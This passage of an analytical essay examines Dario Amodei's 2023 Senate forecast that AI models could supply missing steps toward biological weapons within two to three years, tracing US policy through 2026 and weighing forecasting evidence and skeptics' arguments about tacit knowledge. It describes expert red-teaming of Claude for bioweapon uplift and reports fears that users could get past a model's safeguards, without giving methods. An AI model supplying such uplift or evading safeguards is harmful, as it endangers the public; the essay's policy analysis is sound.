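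Amodei gave a more useful answer than the one Blumenthal's question had invited, which was that Anthropic had tested properly and a rival had not. A rule about qualifications would not have solved the problem Amodei described, since experts can also design a bad test. No one at the hearing compared the graduate students' results with those of Anthropic's experts. Blumenthal still said the contrast showed that voluntary commitments were insufficient, because companies under economic pressure can cut corners.

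Blumenthal then turned to open-weight models. He and Hawley had written to Meta about LLaMA, a language model whose first version had leaked to the public. Amodei said that open release speeds up progress in most sciences and that small and medium-sized models did not seriously worry him. He thought the risks were "relatively limited" even for the largest open models released so far, but he worried that open models were growing along "a very dangerous path." If the most advanced models posed those biological risks in two to three years, open models that kept growing might eventually pose them too, and nobody could then withdraw the models.

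Amodei wanted the senators to challenge advocates of open release to make safeguards that users could not easily remove, which he called a much harder problem than protecting a model on a company's own servers. He did not ask for a ban on open release, but he thought a corporation spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model should have different obligations from the small developers usually associated with open source. Russell suggested making companies liable for harm. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets, he said, a printed warning about how much to keep in one place would not excuse it. Bengio wanted the government to define a dangerous system, because he suspected that the companies that had just made commitments at the White House each had a different definition. Critics later attacked the case for restricting open models more than almost any other part of the warning.

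### The three requests

Amodei asked for a secure supply chain, mandatory testing and auditing, and money for the science of measurement.

Amodei used "supply chain" to mean everything from the machines that make computer chips to the trained models on companies' servers. Securing it was meant to preserve the American lead and keep the technology from people who would misuse it. In his written testimony, he said that companies like his own should have to meet stringent cybersecurity standards, because someone who stole a copy of a model would not need to build one.

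Hawley was more interested in China and asked about limiting or banning components made there. Amodei said he did not know much about that question and worried more about where American technology might end up. He also said that moving chip production to the United States would take five to seven years, while "some of these very scary applications" would arrive in two to three. On that timeline, new factories would come too late to help with the biological danger, but companies could start protecting their existing models immediately.

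Amodei stressed testing more than his other requests. Developers would have to put each new model through rigorous safety tests before releasing it, and outside organizations and government experts in national security would run some of them. In his written testimony, he also called for tests at regular points during training, so that a developer could notice a dangerous ability before finishing the model. Testing would focus first on biology and other threats to national security. The companies at the White House had promised to do some testing, but Amodei wanted Congress to require it for all models and to keep any that failed off the market. He acknowledged that this could slow AI development substantially, and wrote that a slowdown "may be a necessary outcome."

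Amodei said that even after testing, developers would probably, at least once, wrongly judge a model safe, so there also had to be a way to recall or modify it. A recall would do little about an open-weight model, however, because people would already have their own copies. AI companies had no duty to report serious failures, and all three witnesses supported creating one.

Third, Amodei asked Congress to improve the tests by funding both the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that specializes in measurement, and a proposed national resource that would help more researchers study AI. Without good measurement, he said, regulation would be "a rubber stamp." In Anthropic's own project, for example, experts had found that Claude sometimes gave expert-level answers, but there was no accepted test for deciding when such answers became too dangerous to release.

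Amodei did not mind whether Congress created a new agency or gave more powers to an existing one, as long as it acted fast. Blumenthal, Bengio and Russell wanted a new agency.

None of Amodei's three requests was about biology itself. He did not ask for stricter rules on laboratories or companies that make DNA to order, although an attacker would need materials as well as knowledge. Other people brought up those rules.

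### The Biden administration's response

The White House heard about the red teaming before the Senate did. According to Bloomberg Law, Casagrande brought a small black box to his briefing there in the spring of 2023. An AI chatbot had given him a recipe, and the box held a dozen test tubes of the ingredients, which could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly.

*AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon* (Hiebert, 2025) identifies the chatbot as Claude. Hiebert writes that the demonstration confirmed that anyone with an internet connection could now conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction, which is much more than it showed. Casagrande is a biochemist who had spent his career studying such weapons, so his box could not show what a beginner could do. The box also contained only ingredients, and tacit knowledge matters most in putting them together.

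On October 30, 2023, three months after the hearing, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. These included any models that would make it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use biological weapons. The reporting rules covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to assess how people might misuse AI to produce biological weapons, and called for a system to screen purchases of synthetic DNA. Two days later, as Matsakis reported, Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger the lives of millions."

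The published accounts do not establish that the red teaming led to the order, although the order's concern with non-experts closely resembles Amodei's and Anthropic had been briefing officials for months. Matsakis mentioned the order and Amodei's testimony together, but wrote that Amodei's warning echoed concerns from OpenAI, RAND and an Oxford researcher. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks*, an August 2024 report by the Washington think tank CNAS, also attributed the alarm to the chief executives of several leading AI companies, and dated experts' first warnings to soon after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Amodei had not asked for DNA screening. Anthropic's findings were probably one influence among several. The best evidence that they impressed anyone in government is Amodei's own statement that the officials he briefed found them disquieting.

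Some of the same experts later discussed binding rules. On November 29, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) held a meeting on whether new US legal requirements would be feasible and effective, and people from Gryphon and RAND attended. A week later, Casagrande took part in Senator Schumer's forum, "Risk, Alignment and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios."

In his statement to the forum, Casagrande forecast an earlier date than Amodei did. He wrote that if his team had done its study a year later, in 2024, "models that could truly aid misuse might already be available." He was less cautious in another passage, where he said that the models of 2023 might make too many mistakes to help plan a scientific project with many steps, but that on current trends the next year's models would overcome this weakness unless somebody prevented it. He had seen the same red teaming results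 as Amodei, so the results alone did not settle the date.

His recommendations were also milder. He told the senators about a small experiment in which AI had not significantly improved the scientific parts of an attack plan, and said he was "cheered" by the attention AI companies were paying to the problem. He asked for larger experiments but did not press for a particular law.

In July 2024, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote that reducing misuse was a high priority in the AI safety efforts that several governments and international bodies had announced over the previous year. At the July 2023 hearing, Blumenthal had said he wanted to write "real laws, enforceable laws," but the main American rules on AI and biology in this period came from the White House, and a new president could cancel them without a vote in Congress.

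### The order's repeal in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed a new order that effectively ended the safety testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. He suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors.

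Vance's suspicion could apply to Anthropic, which had asked for regulation in 2023. Mandatory tests and strict security would have cost the company money and delayed its products, but a large company can absorb both more easily than a new one. Amodei may have had both public and commercial reasons for his requests, but we can't judge from his motives whether his forecast was correct.

The White House also lost most of its specialists. By the end of Biden's term, it had as many as 30 people working on biosecurity, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Former officials said the team shrank quickly after Trump returned, and that at times nobody in the White House worked only on biosecurity. The Biden administration issued a DNA screening policy in 2024. Trump ordered a revised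 version due by August 2025, but it had still not appeared a year later.

When Amodei's forecast window opened in July 2025, the United States had no mandatory safety tests for AI models, and its policy on DNA screening was unsettled. The administration disputed that it had neglected the problem. A White House official called the Biden policy inadequate and technically limited, and said the administration had been working on biological safety for more than a year, including in the AI plan it published in summer 2025. Trump also told the United Nations that year that he wanted to prevent disasters involving biological weapons.

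### The return of official concern in 2026

The administration became more interested in testing AI models in the spring of 2026, mainly because of hacking. Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems that officials considered it a national security risk. They began discussing a government review of powerful models before release. Platformer reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give the government early access to their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, would examine them.

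Platformer's columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but The Philadelphia Inquirer also traces the administration's change to hacking, and neither article credits the 2023 testimony. Amodei had listed cyberattacks among his worries but told the senators to focus on biology.

On June 2, Trump signed an order that asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron (2026) in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The process is voluntary, as Williams (2026) notes in *Trump's new AI executive order*. It resembles Amodei's second request, but he had considered it essential that participation be mandatory.

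Later that month, the White House intervened much more forcefully against Anthropic itself. In PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said officials feared users could get past the safeguards on a model called Fable 5. The safeguards were meant to prevent help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. He said it was the first known case of the government in effect telling a leading AI company to shut off a model as unsafe for the public. Anthropic replied that other models, including some open ones, could do the same things. In 2023, the company had wanted the government to be able to keep a dangerous model off the market through established tests with known standards. This time, a finding by Amazon researchers raised the alarm, and the public learned little about it.

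The biological dangers of AI received more attention over the summer. OpenAI met several times with the White House and about six agencies to discuss them, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and the White House was starting an initiative involving its cybersecurity office and a senior health official. The newest models had become better at biological research, but scientists still disagreed about how serious the danger was and how soon it might arrive. "The ultimate fears are a ways out," said Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank.

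Congress had plenty of proposals to consider, including fifteen pages of them on biosecurity and AI in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report published in August (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). DNA screening had unusually broad support, which Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributed to national security concerns in both parties, the industry's own support for binding rules, and biosecurity incidents. She also listed congressional gridlock among the obstacles. In October Raj Panjabi argued in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that voluntary safeguards were not enough and that the government needed "clear triggers for action before a crisis."

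The delayed screening policy appeared on November 5, 2026, more than three months after the forecast window closed. Federally funded researchers must now buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who have to verify their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The details come from 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news story based on reporting in the journal *Science*. The government will phase the rules in over 340 days, so they will not be fully in force until October 2027.

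Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also welcomed it, but noted that it applies only to federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said screening was only one of many tools and wanted more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals. The job of carrying out the policy fell to NIST, the agency for which Amodei had requested money in 2023, and the government again did not provide enough funding for the work, as 王 reported. The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative argued in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress could extend the rules to all buyers, and that someone had already drafted the necessary bill.

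## Does a two-to-three-year forecast follow from the findings?

Amodei twice called his forecast a "straightforward extrapolation" in his written testimony, but he extrapolated from different evidence each time. He first reasoned from the general pace of AI progress to great advances across science and engineering, which would also widen the set of people who could "wreak havoc." He then argued from the experts' test results on Claude that AI could supply the missing pieces of a biological weapon.

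About a week after the hearing, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei to make the warning concrete, in the interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Amodei said that people had misunderstood it. He was worried about the steps where the knowledge is scattered across many textbooks or is in none of them. He was not much worried about the frightening things anyone can get a chatbot to say about a disease, because Google can usually supply them too. The models mostly could not yet do the steps that worried him, and he called their tendency to make things up "the thing that's keeping us safe." Comparing the newest models with earlier ones, he saw a trend toward a real problem in two or three years.

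### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning looks roughly like this:

1. The models of 2023 can supply some of the missing pieces, but unreliably.
2. Newer models supply them more reliably than older ones did.
3. The inputs to AI progress will keep growing about as fast as they have been.
4. The pieces that models cannot yet supply are of a kind that better models will learn to supply.
5. Nobody puts appropriate safeguards in place.
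6. Therefore, there is a substantial risk that AI systems will be able to supply all the missing pieces within two to three years.

The 150 hours of testing supported the first premise directly, and the comparison with simulated older versions supported the second. The third premise is about how much companies will spend and how fast engineers will improve chips and algorithms, so no test of Claude could support it.

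The fourth premise got some support, because Gryphon's experts found hardly any questions that the models always got wrong. If the models had failed a third of the questions every time, there would have been reason to suspect a kind of knowledge they could not learn. But written questions cannot test knowledge that nobody has put into words, and some critics doubted that missing knowledge was the main obstacle.

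The fifth premise is a condition that Amodei was asking Congress to make false. He told Patel that the usual training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge in place and only teaches the model not to give it out. Such safeguards could therefore prevent the harm even if the first four premises are true.

Even if all five premises are true, the date in the conclusion does not follow from them. Newer models could be better than older ones and still take ten years to close the remaining gaps. The argument needs a rate of improvement, which might come from the growth figures in the testimony or from the test results.

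### What the growth figures amount to

Amodei wrote in his testimony that one can roughly measure the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He wrote that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. He gave no source for these figures, though he said he had helped document the trend at OpenAI in 2018.

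Doubling every two years means growing by a factor of about 1.41 a year. The slowest combination is therefore 2 × 1.41 × 2, or a factor of about 5.7 a year, and the fastest is 5 × 2 × 2, or a factor of 20.

| Pace | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest | 5.7 times | 32 times | 181 times | 5,800 times |
| Fastest | 20 times | 400 times | 8,000 times | 3.2 million times |

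So models in the forecast window would have had between 32 and 8,000 times the combined inputs of the models Amodei described, a 250-fold range.

The last column is relevant to the claim in Anthropic's post that the risks were two to three years away "rather than five or more." Suppose a model needed 5,000 times the inputs of 2023 to supply every missing piece. The industry would reach that level in a little under three years at the fastest pace and almost five at the slowest. If 30 times were enough, it would take two years even at the slowest pace. In 2023 nobody knew how large a multiple was required, so nobody could use the growth figures alone to choose between Anthropic's two dates.

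Nobody knew because a model's specific abilities don't improve as predictably as its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word on average. The loss improves predictably as the inputs grow, and Amodei told Patel that researchers can sometimes predict it to several significant figures. But he said that "specific abilities are actually very hard to predict," and compared them to the weather on a particular day, as opposed to the average weather. He gave arithmetic and programming as examples of abilities that had sometimes appeared abruptly. Supplying the missing pieces of a biological weapon is also a specific ability. This is probably the best objection to Amodei's Senate forecast, and he made it himself about 35 minutes before defending the forecast.

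His partial answer was that when a model learns to add, the probability it gives to the right answer climbs from one in a million to one in 100,000 to one in a thousand, long before it starts getting sums right. An ability that seems to appear suddenly may develop gradually, in a way that a careful tester can measure. Gryphon's larger test, with 10,000 attempts, could have detected a model that was right only one time in a thousand.

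Patel suggested that a model might go from being right one time in a hundred to one time in ten, and Amodei replied, "Exactly." Their example shows how a date could follow from a measured rate, though the figures were not Gryphon's results. If the two figures belonged to versions a year apart, the odds of a right answer would have risen elevenfold, from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9. If the odds kept rising elevenfold a year, the model would be right 55 percent of the time after one more year and 93 percent after two. If they only tripled each year, it would be right 50 percent of the time after two years and 75 percent after three. A forecast of two to three years would look sensible at the first rate and early at the second.

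Anthropic and Gryphon had the data to calculate such a rate for their own questions but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the forecast came from a fitted curve or from Amodei's experience of watching models gain other abilities. He had plenty of that experience, but it had not always led him to the right conclusion. He admitted to Patel that in 2020 he had doubted whether making models much bigger was still the best way to improve them.

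Patel also got Amodei to give a probability, which no senator had tried to do. Amodei said of the danger arriving in two or three years, "I wouldn't say it's 100%. It could be 50-50." That is much higher than the lowest probability that "a substantial risk" could reasonably mean, but it also means he thought the forecast was about as likely to be wrong as right.

The growth itself could have stopped. Amodei listed some ways this might happen, such as companies running out of training text or computing power. He thought them unlikely, though he said "we could hit a wall tomorrow." When Patel interviewed him again in 2026, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there." That error is small for a prediction about AI as a whole, but the forecast window is only one year wide, and an error of two years could move it to 2028.

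### Why usefulness could rise suddenly

The case for urgency does not depend entirely on fast growth. As the earlier five-step example showed, a moderate improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing a whole job, and the effect is stronger when there are more steps. Take an abstract job of ten steps, each of which succeeds or fails independently of the others, with no second chances:

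| Reliability at each step | Chance that all ten steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy on each step rises from 50 to 70 percent has improved a great deal by the standards of an exam, but it will still almost never complete the whole job. The next 20 points raise its chance of completing the job from 3 percent to 35 percent. Someone who checked only whether the job got done would see almost no progress for years and then a jump, so the small effects that Anthropic reported in 2023 were weak evidence that the effects would still be small in 2025.

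In real work, people can repeat a step that fails. If someone following a model's advice notices each failure and can retry the step once, 70 percent reliability becomes 91 percent, and the chance of finishing all ten steps rises from 3 percent to 39 percent. With two retries it rises to 76 percent, which is higher than the chance with a 95 percent reliable model and no retries. Retries can therefore make a mediocre model useful years earlier than one would expect from the table.

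But people have to notice a failure before they can retry. If half of all failures go unnoticed until the end, a person with 70 percent reliable advice and unlimited retries will finish the job only about 14 percent of the time. Beginners are the least likely to notice failures. Retrying also helps little if the model makes the same mistake every time.

The steps are not really independent, either. A model that understands one part of a subject will probably do well on every step that draws on it. In the extreme case where all ten steps succeed or fail together, a model that is 70 percent reliable at each step has a 70 percent chance of completing all ten.

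Uneven ability has the opposite effect. A model that is right 90 percent of the time at every step finishes all ten steps 35 percent of the time, as the table shows. A model that always succeeds at nine steps and always fails at the tenth also averages 90 percent, but it never finishes. Amodei's forecast was about "all the missing pieces," so the date would depend on the hardest piece. Claude's abilities were uneven in 2023 and still uneven in early 2025. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reported that its latest model did better than human experts at planning one kind of routine DNA work and worse than them at interpreting scientific figures.

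### Casagrande's unique moment

Casagrande made the most dramatic claim about timing. He thought his team had done its study "at a unique time," a year after the risk was low and a year before models might "truly aid misuse." On this view, models would go from harmless to dangerous in about two years, which is consistent with the ten-step table, and the government had months to prepare.

Models did improve on written questions in 2024 about as fast as he expected. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, published that October, cited a widely used test of graduate-level science. The best model score on its hardest section rose from 38.8 percent in November 2023 to 77.3 percent in September 2024, compared with 81.2 percent for human experts. In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, first saw a model beat people with biology PhDs on its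 private set of questions.

The evidence that these models would help an attacker was weaker. OpenAI had rated the risk from GPT-4o in this area as low, but it rated o1-preview, released in September 2024, as medium. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, the company reasoned that the new models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but that those experts already knew a lot and non-experts could not use the models to create one. The essay *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* objects that the finding about trained experts does not show whether the model could also help a novice. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In October, Anthropic judged that the advantage a leading model gave over existing software and the internet was "still relatively small" but growing rapidly.

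Casagrande said only that dangerous models "might" exist by 2024, and he did not define "truly aid." If the phrase includes giving a trained expert some help with planning, he was about right. If he meant that a model could enable a less skilled person to do the work, the danger Amodei had stressed to the Senate, nothing published about the 2024 models shows that they could.

The moment was also less unusual than Amodei thought. He had seen "nascent signs of risk" in July 2023. In October 2024 Anthropic believed it was "substantially closer" to the risks it had warned of, and in March 2025 it reported "early warning" signs while saying that its models still fell short of the level it would consider substantially more dangerous. At any of these times, a tester could have compared the weaker models of the past with the stronger ones to come and concluded that the study had come just in time.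 Anyone who measures steadily improving models is likely to feel this way, so the feeling is weak evidence of how close the danger is.

### How other forecasters did

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the best comparison, a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Respondents predicted when an AI model would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. The median prediction was after 2030, according to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

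The comparison is inexact because Amodei had never predicted a score on this test. But troubleshooting, or knowing what caused a laboratory procedure to go wrong, was his own example when he explained the missing pieces to Patel. He expected models to have such knowledge by 2025 or 2026, and on this test they had it about 21 months after he testified. The median respondent was wrong by more than five years, despite having seen well over a year of progress that Amodei had not. Amodei's forecast of models' knowledge was much closer than the experts' and somewhat closer than Casagrande's, which was too early.

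The experts had also thought this ability would matter. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI matched the top virologists. Taken at face value, o3's result should have raised their estimate fivefold. They could instead conclude, with some reason, that the test measured less than they had assumed. Epoch AI found it hard to say what high scores imply about real danger, even on tests written to capture practical laboratory skill.

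The survey supports Amodei's condition about safeguards, too. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. It fell to 0.4 percent, close to their starting estimate, if AI companies also kept their models' weights private and protected them against jailbreaking, and the law made DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. Amodei had asked the Senate for something like the measures for AI companies, but not for the DNA screening law.

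Forecasters instead overestimated how much AI models would help people with laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a mid-2025 trial in which novices attempted three basic laboratory tasks. The median prediction was that 27 percent of the novices with AI models would complete all three, against 12 percent of those with only the internet. In the trial, 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet-only group did so, a difference small enough to be chance. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with a median prediction of 40 percent for the AI group.

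The experts in the first survey thus underestimated what models would know, while those in the second overestimated what beginners could do with that knowledge. Amodei's forecast covered both, so his success in predicting what models would know does not show that he was right about beginners. Most of the forecasters became more cautious after learning the trial's result. They expected 7 percent of beginners with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030, a slow rise without a sudden jump like the one in the ten-step table.

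## Why were skeptics unconvinced?

The most detailed criticism of Anthropic's forecast came out of an argument about open-weight models. In the autumn of 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper predicting that some future models would be too dangerous to release openly. To show that the danger might be close, the paper quoted Anthropic's statement that the biological risks could materialize in two to three years. In November, the anonymous blogger 1a3orn responded with *Propaganda or Science*, an essay that checked every citation on biological risk 1a3orn could find in the paper.

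Some citations were to general background, some to statements by Anthropic and OpenAI, and several to one classroom exercise at MIT. 1a3orn thought Anthropic's statements were the best of these sources but still offered far too little evidence to justify a law.

The essay set two minimum conditions for restricting open models. Under the "principle of substitution," a model has to provide information that people can't easily get elsewhere. Under the "blocker principle," the lack of that information has to be a significant obstacle to making a weapon. Both conditions also apply to Amodei's forecast. Knowledge isn't missing if anyone can look it up, and supplying missing knowledge won't help would-be attackers much if something else is stopping them.

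### Could people find the same information elsewhere?

Anthropic had written that a model could speed up an attacker's work compared with having only the internet. 1a3orn questioned how the company knew this, asking whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same knowledge online, and whether the advantage would disappear if the attacker also had biology textbooks or a subscription to some academic journals. Anthropic's post didn't answer either question.

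Anthropic's best defense is that the experts deliberately asked about knowledge they believed was hard to find, and Amodei had testified that some of it was not on Google or in textbooks. A specialist's opinion on this is some evidence, but specialists can misjudge what a patient amateur would find, and neither Anthropic nor Gryphon reported checking.

The MIT exercise had the same gap. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, a 2023 paper by Soice, Rocha, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, described a class in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training had one hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate pathogens, outlined how scientists obtain such organisms, and gave advice for people without laboratory skills. The paper concluded that AI "can exacerbate catastrophic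 biological risks."

No group used only a search engine, so the class could not measure uplift. Students could also search on their own devices, so some of what they found may not have depended on the chatbots. After running a few searches, 1a3orn believed that a non-expert could easily find most of the alarming material.

In a note at the end, Soice and colleagues called their method "a qualitative classroom exercise" and not a rigorous experiment. They also wrote that chatbots could not yet reliably guide non-experts through causing a pandemic. Others who cited the work tended to omit these qualifications, but Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) did remind readers that identifying a virus on a screen is different from making it in a laboratory and releasing it.

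Critics grouped an MIT class exercise with Anthropic's project because policy papers cited the two together for the same conclusion, and neither came with a published comparison. Faouzi Braza, commenting on an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected that the MIT class had no control group and that Anthropic and Gryphon had shared no data. But the class involved only three group-hours of work by beginners, and the resulting paper reported what the chatbots had told them. Anthropic paid for 150 hours of work by experts and kept the results secret. The flaws in the MIT exercise therefore show almost nothing about whether Gryphon's experts were right.

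A second study from Esvelt's circle made the dispute angrier. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tested an open-weight model and concluded that releasing "future, more capable" ones would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however well their makers had safeguarded them. This study also had no control group that used only the internet. One author conceded in the comments under 1a3orn's essay that such a group would have made the work substantially more rigorous, and agreed that the study did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts.

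The same author then gave the strongest reply to the substitution objection. People use language models as cheap experts, even when the information is available elsewhere, because models can explain a difficult idea, answer a follow-up question and suggest what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The author asked whether anyone who was sure that models wouldn't help with biological weapons would also bet that they would have roughly no effect on ordinary biology research in the next three to ten years.

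1a3orn had already considered a version of this argument and thought it would apply equally to search engines. If nobody had invented good internet search until 2020, a worried biologist could have truthfully written that search engines simplify information for non-experts and save them from searching through printed journals. Most people would still not have wanted to ban search engines. Another commenter answered that small inconveniences stop a surprising number of people, so removing them can matter even when the information was already available.

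Both sides have a point, and they disagree about the size of the risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) tried to make that question more precise by focusing on marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what already exists. Its six-step test covers the threat, the existing risk, the existing defenses, the evidence of added risk, how easily society could defend itself, and the analyst's assumptions. The paper applied the test to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found six incomplete. The biosecurity study, by Gopal and colleagues, skipped four of the six steps, including evidence of added risk. The paper noted that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong.

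Anthropic gave its own answer two years later in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), writing that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information and that a website can't help someone who gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar process. By then it could also point to controlled trials in which people with Claude wrote better plans than people with only the internet. 1a3orn had asked for this kind of comparison, though these trials tested plans on paper and used much newer models. In February 2026, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* described the search-engine objection as a feature of "early skepticism." Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic risks, told the magazine that getting an answer already put together is starkly different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces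 yourself."

### Is information the main obstacle?

1a3orn illustrated the blocker principle with the atomic bomb. The main obstacle to building one is probably getting refined uranium, so governments control uranium rather than physics textbooks. If knowledge made up only 0.1 percent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a language model could remove at most that 0.1 percent.

This arithmetic is misleading because the obstacles multiply. Suppose one would-be attacker in ten can get all the necessary information, and one in a hundred of those can do everything else. Then one in a thousand succeeds. If a model gives everybody the information, one in a hundred succeeds, which is ten times as many, even though the practical work is still the harder part. But if nine in ten could already find the information, the model raises the number of successes by only about 11 percent. And if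 only one in ten million can do the practical work, almost nobody succeeds even after a tenfold increase. So the objection is strongest when the practical obstacles are nearly insurmountable, and several specialists have argued that they are.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the George Mason scholar who told Matsakis in 2023 that AI could not replicate hands-on skill, makes the fullest case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She gives the example of a Soviet weapon that scientists designed in Russia and a factory in Kazakhstan had to produce. Even with detailed written instructions and samples, the factory took five years. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team of the original designers came to work beside them. They then had to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions, and the resulting weapon differed from the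 original.

She distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. An individual has skills, some of them unconscious, that a colleague can learn only by working with them for a long time. A team knows things that no member knows alone, and this knowledge tends to be lost when the team splits up. An organization has habits that help or hinder its experiments. On this view, even error-free instructions from a chatbot are only more written information. A beginner also can't tell which instructions are wrong.

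Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also criticizes threat assessments for concentrating on the first stage, designing or obtaining an organism, and neglecting the later ones. That criticism applies less to Anthropic's 2023 project, since Casagrande said his questions covered the whole pathway. But the questions tested only whether a model could describe each stage, and the factory in Kazakhstan had struggled despite having plenty of descriptions.

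Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thinks one step, finding out how a new organism will spread in the real world, is much harder than the rest. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), he argues that nobody can calculate this from the organism's design, because it depends almost entirely on the people, animals and surroundings the organism encounters. Developers would have to find out by testing, which is slow and expensive. He compares the problem to the equation Y = X + 7, which even a superintelligent AI could not solve without more information. He concludes that a group with few resources could not make a new organism capable of a global catastrophe.

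If Montague is right, the most extreme fears about chatbots are unfounded. His argument counts less against Amodei's forecast, because it concerns new organisms and global disasters. Amodei warned of "a large-scale biological attack," which could be much smaller and could use something that already exists. Montague expects known diseases to be more manageable because doctors understand them, but they could still kill many people. His estimate that this step is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones also rests on theory rather than measurements.

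The third version of the objection drew on history. *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sponsored by the US State Department, argued that more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded if biological weapons were simple to make. Attacks by non-state groups have been rare and crude. The article held that the skill to handle living material through every stage of development is a greater barrier than obtaining it.

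In June 2023, Jonas Sandbrink, then a researcher at Oxford, had replied in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) that language models might remove some of the barriers earlier weapons programs faced. He suggested that some of those programs failed partly because their scientists misunderstood things that ChatGPT readily explains. If so, their failures show how hard the work was without such help and are a poor guide to the future. But he left open how much better chatbots were than search engines, and nobody can test whether a chatbot would have changed the outcome of a failed program.

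The historical record is also weak evidence for either side because few people want to commit a biological attack. Transformer notes that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet attacks remain extremely rare, so a lack of knowledge can't be the only reason. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told the magazine that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. With so few cases, it is hard to say how many people gave up because they lacked knowledge and how many never tried.

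Anthropic addressed the obstacle question in its September 2025 post. It argued that cheaper DNA, standard kits and widely sold equipment have made materials less of a barrier, so know-how accounts for more of the barrier that remains. It also divided tacit knowledge into physical skill, such as recognizing a subtle visual cue at the right moment, and "received wisdom," the parts of a procedure that experienced people know but nobody wrote into the instructions. A model could plausibly learn the second kind. The company admitted that it would be less worried if the barriers were high enough to stop any novice in a laboratory, and it called for larger experiments, since its own pilot had only eight participants.

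Other people have argued that the physical part is smaller than it looks. Götting suspects that people call some knowledge tacit because it consists of many scattered facts, which a model can hold at once but a human can't without years of practice connecting them. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, studied a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb using complex chemical syntheses. They argue that models can put into words much of what makes such a project succeed, and that safety assessments create false confidence when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their example shows that a determined person working outside a laboratory can do more than experts might expect. But his work was chemical, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends on the fragility of living things.

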